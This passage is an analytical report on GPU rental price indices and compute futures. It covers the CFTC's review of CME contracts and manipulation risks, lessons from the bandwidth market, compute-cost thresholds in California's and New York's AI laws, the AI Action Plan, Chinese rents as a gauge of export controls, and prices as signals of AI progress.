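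The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), published on 21 August, contains several dozen questions about whether GPU rents meet that standard. The agency provisionally thinks compute may lack some of the usual features of a commodity that supports futures: interchangeable units, standard terms and enough trading.

The regulator's most basic concern is that it can't see most of the prices. It understands that private deals between two companies account for most of the market's value. It asks what share of rentals take place at published prices, and whether it should allow a contract that settles against data it can't observe, verify or monitor. It also asks how many transactions and contributors a settlement price needs. Existing indices require few contributors, with a minimum of three sources for a CCIR rate and five sellers for the draft CF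 Benchmarks index.

The CFTC also asks about sellers who could influence an index. Some indices use prices that sellers post. A seller could change its price, move capacity into or out of a marketplace the index tracks, or refuse to trade on key days.

Suppose an index gives one neocloud a weight of 25% and all sellers charge $2.77. If the neocloud raises its posted price by 30%, the index rises by 7.5%, or about 21 cents. On 10,000 futures contracts of 730 hours each, that is worth about $1.5 million. Normally the neocloud would lose customers to its competitors, but in a shortage it might lose none, because a seller with no chips left, like CoreWeave in August 2026, can post any price. An index maker can reduce the danger by excluding prices for chips that customers can't rent, or by averaging prices over a month so that the seller has to keep up the false price for longer.

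These two concerns conflict. Anyone can check a posted price, but the seller can change it at will. A price from a completed deal is harder to fake because somebody has to pay it, but usually only the two companies and the index maker know it. An exchange could solve part of the problem by giving the CFTC access to the deals behind an index, and the agency asks whether exchanges should have to arrange this access with every marketplace and seller that contributes prices. That might be feasible for an index that draws on a dozen neoclouds, but it looks impractical for one like Silicon Data's, with tens of thousands of listings.

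The CFTC asks whether one seller's GPU-hour can replace another's and, if not, what quality adjustments would be needed. It thinks a working market would probably need to standardise both the index and any capacity that sellers deliver. The agency also mentions futures on tokens instead of chip-hours. These would avoid the problem of differences between machines, but token prices depend on the quality of the AI model, which is harder to measure.

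The CFTC also asks commenters how to estimate the amount of compute sellers could deliver, which regulators need to know to limit how many contracts one trader may hold. Such estimates are uncertain. A footnote cites a paper in which the economist Federico Bandi calculates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 provided services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year. Divided by Epoch AI's count of about 21 million H100-equivalents, that is $2.30 to $7.10 per hour for each one. The ends of this range are close to Silicon Data's neocloud and hyperscaler prices, so the choice between those two prices may account for most of the range.

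### The delays and the argument over them

CME missed its October launch date. On 21 September the CFTC told the exchange that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review by 45 days to 9 November, according to *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The public could comment until 20 October, and by the end of that month the agency had received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

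In November the CFTC extended its review again. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫* relays a Financial Times report that the agency would add at least 60 days and hold more meetings with the companies that compile indices. A person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the agency wanted the market to succeed from its first day and would not let Wall Street rush it. 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026) adds that, according to documents obtained by The Information, the CFTC had asked CME to postpone voluntarily. The agency's rules would explain that request, because they allow one extension of 45 days for a novel or complex product, and a longer one only if the exchange agrees in writing. Sixty days from 9 November is 8 January 2027, which the European announcement gives as the end of the review. The CFTC had neither approved nor rejected the contracts when the European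 ones opened on 3 December.

In August, CME's chairman, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review, complaining that Kalshi already offers a similar product (Bautzer 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). His point about consistency is fair, because anyone who manipulated an index of GPU rents could already profit from event contracts that settle on it. But futures would attract banks, neoclouds and hedge funds with much larger positions, which would make manipulation more profitable. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, called extra scrutiny normal for a new market, although her company supplies CME's index and has as much to lose from a delay as CME does.

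Supporters of futures also see the lack of public prices as a reason to start trading. In CME's August announcement, Li says that companies have long paid very different amounts for the same capacity without knowing who got the better deal, and that futures would give them a public price to compare against. In *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue* (2026), Perpetuals.com cites a BCG estimate that more liquid and transparent compute markets could be worth up to $140 billion a year. CME and Perpetuals.com both earn money from trading.

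Futures could improve the data if sellers began reporting deals to make the index more accurate, but they could also make it worse, because a neocloud that holds futures has a reason to hide how many chips it has left. The CFTC asks whether futures would change what sellers disclose. Nobody has evidence either way yet. The contracts in Cyprus may provide some, but they involve only a few professional traders on a small venue, so they won't show what happens when large sellers hold large positions.

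The CFTC's caution seems reasonable for contracts that settle on posted prices while sellers have few chips to spare. Starting with low limits on each trader's position would reduce the reward for manipulation and still produce forward prices, though these would be less reliable because fewer people would trade the contracts.

### The bandwidth market

Around 1999 energy companies tried to turn another kind of technical capacity, telecommunications bandwidth, into a commodity. Enron, then one of the largest American gas traders, planned to trade it the way it traded gas. In December 1999 it traded a month's use of a circuit between New York and Los Angeles with the network operator Global Crossing. Other energy companies set up trading desks, and start-ups opened bandwidth exchanges, but the market had almost disappeared by the end of 2001.

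One problem was that circuits varied in quality. Traders could specify a circuit's speed and the cities at each end, but two circuits that matched on both could still differ in how often they failed, how fast the owner repaired them, how long a new customer waited for a connection and which buildings they reached. The industry never settled on one standard for these differences, so a buyer couldn't treat one company's circuit as a replacement for another's. The large carriers had little reason to help, because a public price would have let their customers bargain harder.

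It is hard to say how much the missing standard mattered, because two other problems might have ended the market even with good standards. Carriers had laid far more fibre than customers needed, and prices collapsed. Enron, which ran the most active trading desk, went bankrupt in December 2001.

GPU-hours have similar weaknesses, since their quality also differs between sellers. But Nvidia sells the same chips to everyone, so the basic product is easier to define than a circuit. Cash settlement also removes the need to deliver anything, though the index maker must still decide which GPU-hours are similar enough in quality to count as the same product.

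The bandwidth crash also shows why it is risky to estimate quantity from price. Internet traffic was growing and there was more installed fibre than ever, while the price of a long-distance circuit collapsed because carriers had built too far ahead of demand.

Architect's plan for its American exchange comes closest to what the bandwidth traders lacked. In July Architect Financial Technologies (2026) announced that customers would be able to exchange futures for real GPU capacity, with published price adjustments for different chip versions, memory sizes and locations. Grain exchanges have long adjusted prices for different grades of wheat in a similar way. At Lambda's prices, the PCIe version of the H100 costs 24% less than the SXM version, so with an adjustment of that size, a trader with a contract for SXM capacity at $2.60 could accept PCIe capacity at about $1.97. Architect's listed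 adjustments don't cover the speed of the network between servers, the failure rate or the quality of support, for which customers of the most expensive sellers pay the most.

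## How rental prices are used or proposed in policy

California's legislature passed an AI safety bill in 2024 that depended on the price of renting computers, months before Silicon Data launched the first daily index of GPU rental prices. New York's legislature passed a similar bill in June 2025, and a month later the White House proposed a financial market for compute to help universities and start-ups. Supporters of compute futures hope the prices will show how fast AI is advancing. Analysts could also compare GPU rental prices in China with those elsewhere to judge American export controls.

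### Cost thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. In the text archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the two main conditions for covering a model were that its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that this computing cost more than $100 million at "the average market prices of cloud compute" when training began. Developers would have worked out the cost themselves, as long as they did so reasonably. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to CalMatters' *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

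An earlier draft of SB 1047 had no such cost condition. It covered any model trained with at least 10^26 operations or likely to match what that much computing could have achieved in 2024. The blogger thezvi wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the change severely weakened the bill. The draft would have covered a developer who found a cheaper way to reach the same ability, but the final bill would not. The cost condition is sensible, though, because computing gets cheaper over the years. Without it, a university might one day need a yearly audit for a model that was no longer among the most capable.

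To see when the condition matters, an analyst can convert operations into hours:

GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If training achieves 35% of that, 10^26 operations take about 80 million GPU-hours, which cost $100 million at $1.25 an hour. Nearly all H100 rents in 2025 and 2026 were higher. Three-year contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025, and the only prices below $1.25 in the previous sections are for interruptible chips on marketplaces. For a developer who achieved 35% on H100s rented at the higher prices, the cost condition would have made no difference, because any run that met the operations threshold would also have met the cost threshold.

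The table shows this run and two others at three prices. Silicon Data's neocloud index rose from just under $2.00 in January 2026 to about $2.60 in June, when its hyperscaler index was about $7.40.

| Training run on H100s at 35% of peak speed | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.00 | Cost at $2.60 | Cost at $7.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, 16-bit | 80 million | $160 million | $209 million | $594 million |
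| 10^26 operations, 8-bit | 40 million | $80 million | $104 million | $297 million |
| 5 × 10^25 operations, 16-bit | 40 million | $80 million | $104 million | $297 million |

For a developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic, the rental price determines whether the bill applies. The H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit, so the same number of operations takes half as many hours. The bill would have covered the model at June's neocloud price but not at January's.

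SB 1047 would not initially have covered a run of 5 × 10^25 operations at any rental price, because the run was below the bill's operations threshold. From 2027, however, a state agency could have changed that threshold, while the $100 million cost threshold would have stayed the same. If the agency had lowered the operations threshold to 3 × 10^25, the bill would have covered this run at $2.60 per GPU-hour but not at $2.00.

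The choice of index also affects how long a model trained with 10^26 operations stays covered. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, the cost of the 16-bit run falls from $209 million to $100 million in under three years. A cost of $594 million would take more than six years to fall that far. The bill adjusted the $100 million threshold each year for consumer prices, which have little to do with compute prices. In a year like 2026, when rents rose, the cost condition would have become easier to meet.

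New York's legislature used almost the same two conditions in the RAISE Act. The first version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defines compute cost as the cost of the final training run, excluding experiments and failed runs, at "average published market prices" for US cloud compute when training starts. The word "published" would probably exclude prices in the private contracts that large developers sign, and it favours list prices, which are higher.

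The first version also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one of similar ability. A distilled copy of a covered model was itself covered if its compute cost more than $5 million. No minimum number of operations applied, so the price mattered far more here. Distilling a model on 460 H100s for 90 days takes about a million GPU-hours, which cost $2.0 million, $2.6 million or $7.4 million at the three prices in the table. Only the hyperscaler price puts the model above the threshold. A large developer who used a lower price could have released the model without the safety protocol that the act required. The penalty for a first violation was up to $10 million.

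*RTFB*, a commentary on the first version, calls the definition of compute cost "as clear and generous as one could hope". It is generous because the developer chooses the price, and the act did not specify which chips, sellers or contract lengths belong in the average. A regulator who disagreed would have had to show that the developer's figure was unreasonable, at a time when reputable indices for one chip ranged from $2 to more than $7. The best defence of the rule is that precision seldom matters for the largest models. A run that costs $500 million at neocloud prices costs more than $100 million at any price a developer could defend.

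New York removed the cost condition from its RAISE Act before the courts could test it. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but not the cost condition. The count now includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes to an earlier model. The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue.

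Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amended act's revenue threshold matches the one in SB 53, the law California adopted after the veto. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation to $1 million. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the two laws also use the same operations threshold, so neither state now needs a price for compute to apply its law.

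Revenue is easier to check because companies already have to count it for their accounts, but it measures the size of the business rather than the size of the training run. A start-up that raised $2 billion, spent $300 million on one model and sold nothing would have been a large developer under the first version of New York's law. Under the amended version, it must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it need not publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks or send the state quarterly summaries of its risk assessments.

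A future law that uses a price could leave less room for argument by naming one index, one chip and one type of rental, and averaging the price over several months. The private company that publishes the index would then have some power over which models the law covers, and it might change its method or stop publishing. Counting operations avoids this problem because developers can do it without market data. The count is also about the same in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

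### A compute market for universities and small firms

Getting a lot of compute often requires a long contract with a hyperscaler, which most academics and many start-ups can't afford. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposes to help them by improving the financial market for compute. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) cites the spot and forward markets that already exist for commodities. It calls on the federal standards agency NIST, the White House science office and the National Science Foundation to work with industry to speed up the development of such a market. The foundation would contribute through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing.

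The plan does not say how universities would get compute through this market. One way is resale, which some customers already do with parts of their clusters, according to SemiAnalysis. A spot market with standard terms would make it easier for a company with idle chips to rent them to a laboratory that needs them for a week. Forward contracts could help with budgets. A research group that will receive a grant next year could agree on a price now and know how many GPU hours it can afford.

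Interconnect's newsletter post *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* argues that a better market for spare GPU hours would do little to help universities. Neoclouds borrow heavily to buy chips, so they build large clusters only once a big AI developer has committed to rent them for at least three years. That leaves almost nothing for a university when the site opens.

Futures might partly solve this by replacing the big developer's commitment. For example, suppose a neocloud wants to buy 1,000 B200s and needs an average of $4.00 an hour per chip to cover its costs. It sells futures on all 1,000 chips for the next three years at $4.50. If rents then fall to $3.00, the neocloud could rent to universities by the week at that price and still receive $4.50 an hour, because the futures pay the other $1.50.

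The futures hedge works only while the chips are busy. If 70% of the hours are rented at $3.00, the neocloud earns $2.10 per available hour plus $1.50 from the futures, and the total of $3.60 is less than it needs. A developer on a three-year contract pays for idle hours too, so a lender would still prefer that contract. The neocloud also needs buyers for its futures, and hedging 1,000 chips for 36 months would take 36,000 of CME's contracts.

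*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, found no federal spot, forward or similar market for compute as of 27 August 2026. It counted seven of the plan's 103 recommendations as completed and 54 as partly carried out. Private companies have gone further. In August, Nvidia and six financial institutions signed preliminary agreements to create platforms that would let investors finance AI computing as an asset class. Cheaper finance could lead to more chips, but the agreements as described don't reserve any for small customers.

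The CFTC has been the most active federal body, although the plan's recommendation doesn't mention it. Its request for comment cites the plan, according to *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026), a note by lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher. The agency's chairman, Michael Selig, said America "cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute". Even so, the agency has kept CME's contracts under review. If it approves them, a small laboratory could in principle use them, since one contract is worth only about $1,900 at $2.60 an hour. But most laboratories have no broker or authority to trade futures, and a cash payment from a contract would not get them a chip during a shortage.

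Direct allocation has reached more people so far. The Wilson Center reports that NAIRR has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with resources from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. The programme allocates computing time without needing a market price. An index would still help value the computing that companies donate, although the choice of index would matter there too.

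The indices can already help a university judge whether a quote is fair. A grant of $500,000 rents about 22 H100s for a year at $2.60 an hour each, but fewer than eight at $7.40. Many universities buy from the hyperscaler that already runs their other systems, and a purchasing officer who sees both figures can at least ask what the extra money pays for. Public prices could help small buyers in this way before anyone trades a future, although they don't increase the budget or the number of chips.

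### Chinese rents and American export controls

American export controls aim to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use. If the controls work, chips should be scarcer in China than elsewhere, and the same chip should cost more to rent there:

rent gap = rent in China ÷ rent abroad − 1

An analyst could track the gap in rental prices between regions every day, whereas the number of smuggled chips is known only very roughly. If the gap widened after a new rule, that would suggest the rule was effective. The best public data for this comparison are SMM's rental indices, which cover 19 combinations of chip and region.

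The highest H100 rent SMM reported for the Yangtze River Delta in September 2026 was 85,000 yuan per server per month. That is 14.8 yuan per chip-hour, or about $2.10, assuming eight chips per server, 720 hours per month and seven yuan to the dollar. Silicon Data's American price was close to $3 in early August and $2.77 in early October. The H100 was therefore about a quarter cheaper to rent in China, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

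Part of the difference arises because SMM quotes whole servers by the month, while Silicon Data's index follows on-demand rents for single chips. The Chinese rent is only about 10% below SemiAnalysis' one-year contract price of $2.35 from March, but American rents had risen since then. SMM's figure may also be too low, because customers can't always get a server at the quoted rent. The customer who offered 100,000 yuan and found nothing was offering about $2.50 an hour.

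Purchase prices fit the theory better. In the same report, SMM recorded a Chinese offer of a complete H100 server for 3.4 million yuan (about $486,000), 50% above Hashrate Index's median of $324,438 for a new one elsewhere. American rules have barred Nvidia from selling the H100 to China since the chip came out, so the offer probably includes the cost and risk of evading the controls. SMM doesn't say where the server came from, and it warns that a single quote does not represent the market.

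If both Chinese figures are right, a buyer there pays much more for a server and earns less from it. A year's rent at 85,000 yuan a month is 30% of the price of the server. A year at $2.35 an hour is 51% of the price abroad. Several things could explain why anyone in China would accept the lower return:

- Many owners bought their servers earlier, at lower prices, and can rent them out cheaply.
- An H100 may keep its value longer in China, because customers there have more trouble getting the newer chips that would replace it.
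- Some operators receive public support. SMM found a university in north-western China charging 1.2 yuan an hour for a gaming chip that a commercial platform rented for 1.92 yuan.
- The 3.4 million yuan may be an asking price that nobody has paid.

Rents depend on demand as much as supply. Chinese AI companies may have less revenue to spend on compute, in which case rents can stay low while chips are scarce. They also have substitutes for the H100. Li and colleagues tested their metering system on ten servers at a site in Shanghai, of which six used Chinese chips, two used Nvidia's weaker H20 and two used AMD chips. Customers who switch to Huawei's Ascend or rent chips in a foreign data centre no longer bid for an H100 at home, so its rent falls. The rent gap looks the same either way, although the controls have forced customers who switch to Ascend onto hardware they might not have chosen,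 while customers who rent abroad have more or less avoided the controls.

Smuggling limits the purchase premium. If smuggling a server into China adds 50% to its cost, dealers will bring in more whenever the premium rises above 50%, and the premium will fall back. The premium then measures how hard the rules are to evade, and enforcement officers could use it to tell whether a crackdown had raised smugglers' costs. But it would be 50% whether smugglers had delivered 290,000 H100-equivalents or 1.6 million, so it can't narrow Epoch AI's range.

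Changes in the gap between Chinese and American rents are more informative than its level, since subsidies and differences in service usually change slowly. For example, if Chinese H100 rents rise by 20% in the two months after a new rule takes effect while American rents rise by 5%, Chinese rents have risen 14% relative to American ones, and the steady differences cancel out. The comparison can still fail if companies stock up before the rule starts, the exchange rate moves, or a popular Chinese model comes out in the same period. It also requires prices for the same type of rental in both countries, which SMM and Silicon Data do not provide.

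A chip that the controls restrict more tightly than the H100 might give a clearer result, but the Chinese data on the H200 are inconclusive. A buyer in southern China budgeted 134,000 yuan a month for an H200 server, which a supplier considered workable. That is 58% more than the H100's rent, for a chip with the same arithmetic speed and more memory. The premium could come from controls on the H200, the value of memory to companies that run AI agents, or a few urgent buyers.

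### Prices as a warning signal

Supporters of compute futures argue that futures prices would be a constant public forecast of AI progress, made by people with money at stake. If AI developers expect their next models to be much more useful, they will want more compute to train and run them, and futures prices for later dates should rise today. Some supporters also propose futures on the output of AI models, priced per token.

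In theory, comparing chip rental prices with token prices would separate demand for AI from improvements in efficiency. If a chip costs $2.60 an hour and a million tokens sell for $1.00, a seller who just covers the cost of the chip must produce 2.6 million tokens an hour. If futures for next year put the chip at the same price and a million tokens at $0.50, traders expect the chip to produce 5.2 million tokens an hour. But sellers' profit margins can change quickly, as Anthropic's did, and a falling margin could halve the token price without any technical progress. The contracts would also have to specify a fixed quality of model, because a lower token price might otherwise reflect only a worse model.

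A compute price alone is hard to interpret as a sign of AI progress, because a breakthrough that raises demand and an accident at a chip factory can raise the price by the same amount. Progress can also lower the price. If a more efficient training method let developers reach the same ability with fewer chips, rents could fall even as AI improved faster.

Forward prices also depend on how well customers know their own needs. A power company can predict much of its customers' demand years ahead. Researchers who train models often learn how much compute a project needs only while doing it, and their estimates may be off by a factor of ten. The largest developers do have to plan, since they commit to data centres years in advance. But if they trade little because they already have private contracts, the futures price will mostly reflect other traders' views.

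Rental prices are better suited to warning of scarcity, as the one-year contract price did a month or two before GPUs sold out in early 2026. A public research programme could use such a warning to reserve chips before its researchers need them. A false alarm would do little harm, since the programme would only have booked some compute too early. Mistakes would do more harm if a regulator took a price rise as evidence of dangerous AI progress.

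No AI regulator or statistical agency appears to use GPU rents to monitor AI capacity or progress. The nearest official statistic is the US producer price index for cloud services, which measures inflation. The CFTC is studying rents to decide whether futures can safely settle on them. To judge whether the prices are reliable, it is asking for data on the size of the market and the share held by the largest suppliers.

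Chinese authorities count compute directly. Li and colleagues describe national standards that add up the theoretical peak speed of installed chips, with quarterly reports and random checks of electricity and network meters. China's industry ministry has also selected DataCanvas's billing unit, "one degree of compute", as a model example. One unit equals 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second sustained for an hour, which is the output of an A100 at full speed. Li and colleagues criticise the standards because rated speed overstates what customers receive, but the standards do at least measure a quantity of compute.

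A regulator who wants to oversee dangerous AI systems needs to know who is using the chips, and a price can't show that. On the assumptions used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in both New York's and California's laws, takes about 37,000 H100s for 90 days. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly 43 million H100-equivalents shipped by September 2026. At an elasticity of 0.5, renting those chips would raise the price by about half a percent if as much as a third of the world's compute were available on short terms, and by about 9% if only 2% were. But Silicon Data's H100 index also moved by about 9% between December 2025 and January 2026, with no single identifiable cause. A developer using its own chips might not affect the rental price at all.

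Location is almost as hard to infer. An American index averages prices from sellers in many places, and a customer in another country may be using a chip in Texas. The Larsen and colleagues note reports that the CFTC is asking how brokers in compute futures should check their customers' identities, because compute is geopolitically sensitive. Such checks would identify the people who trade the futures, who may not be the people renting the chips.

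The price also doesn't show what the chips are used for. A B200 costs the same whether the customer uses it to train a model, answer questions from the public or simulate the weather. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, anyone monitoring AI would have learned far more from the names of the two companies and the site's address than from the rent.

Laws can describe large concentrations of chips without using prices. AGORA's copy of SB 1047 defines a computing cluster as machines connected by a network of more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or 50,000 in 8-bit arithmetic, so the definition would need to state a precision to be exact. An inspector could still apply it by counting the chips in a building, and Epoch AI already estimates such counts from outside, partly from satellite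 images and power permits.
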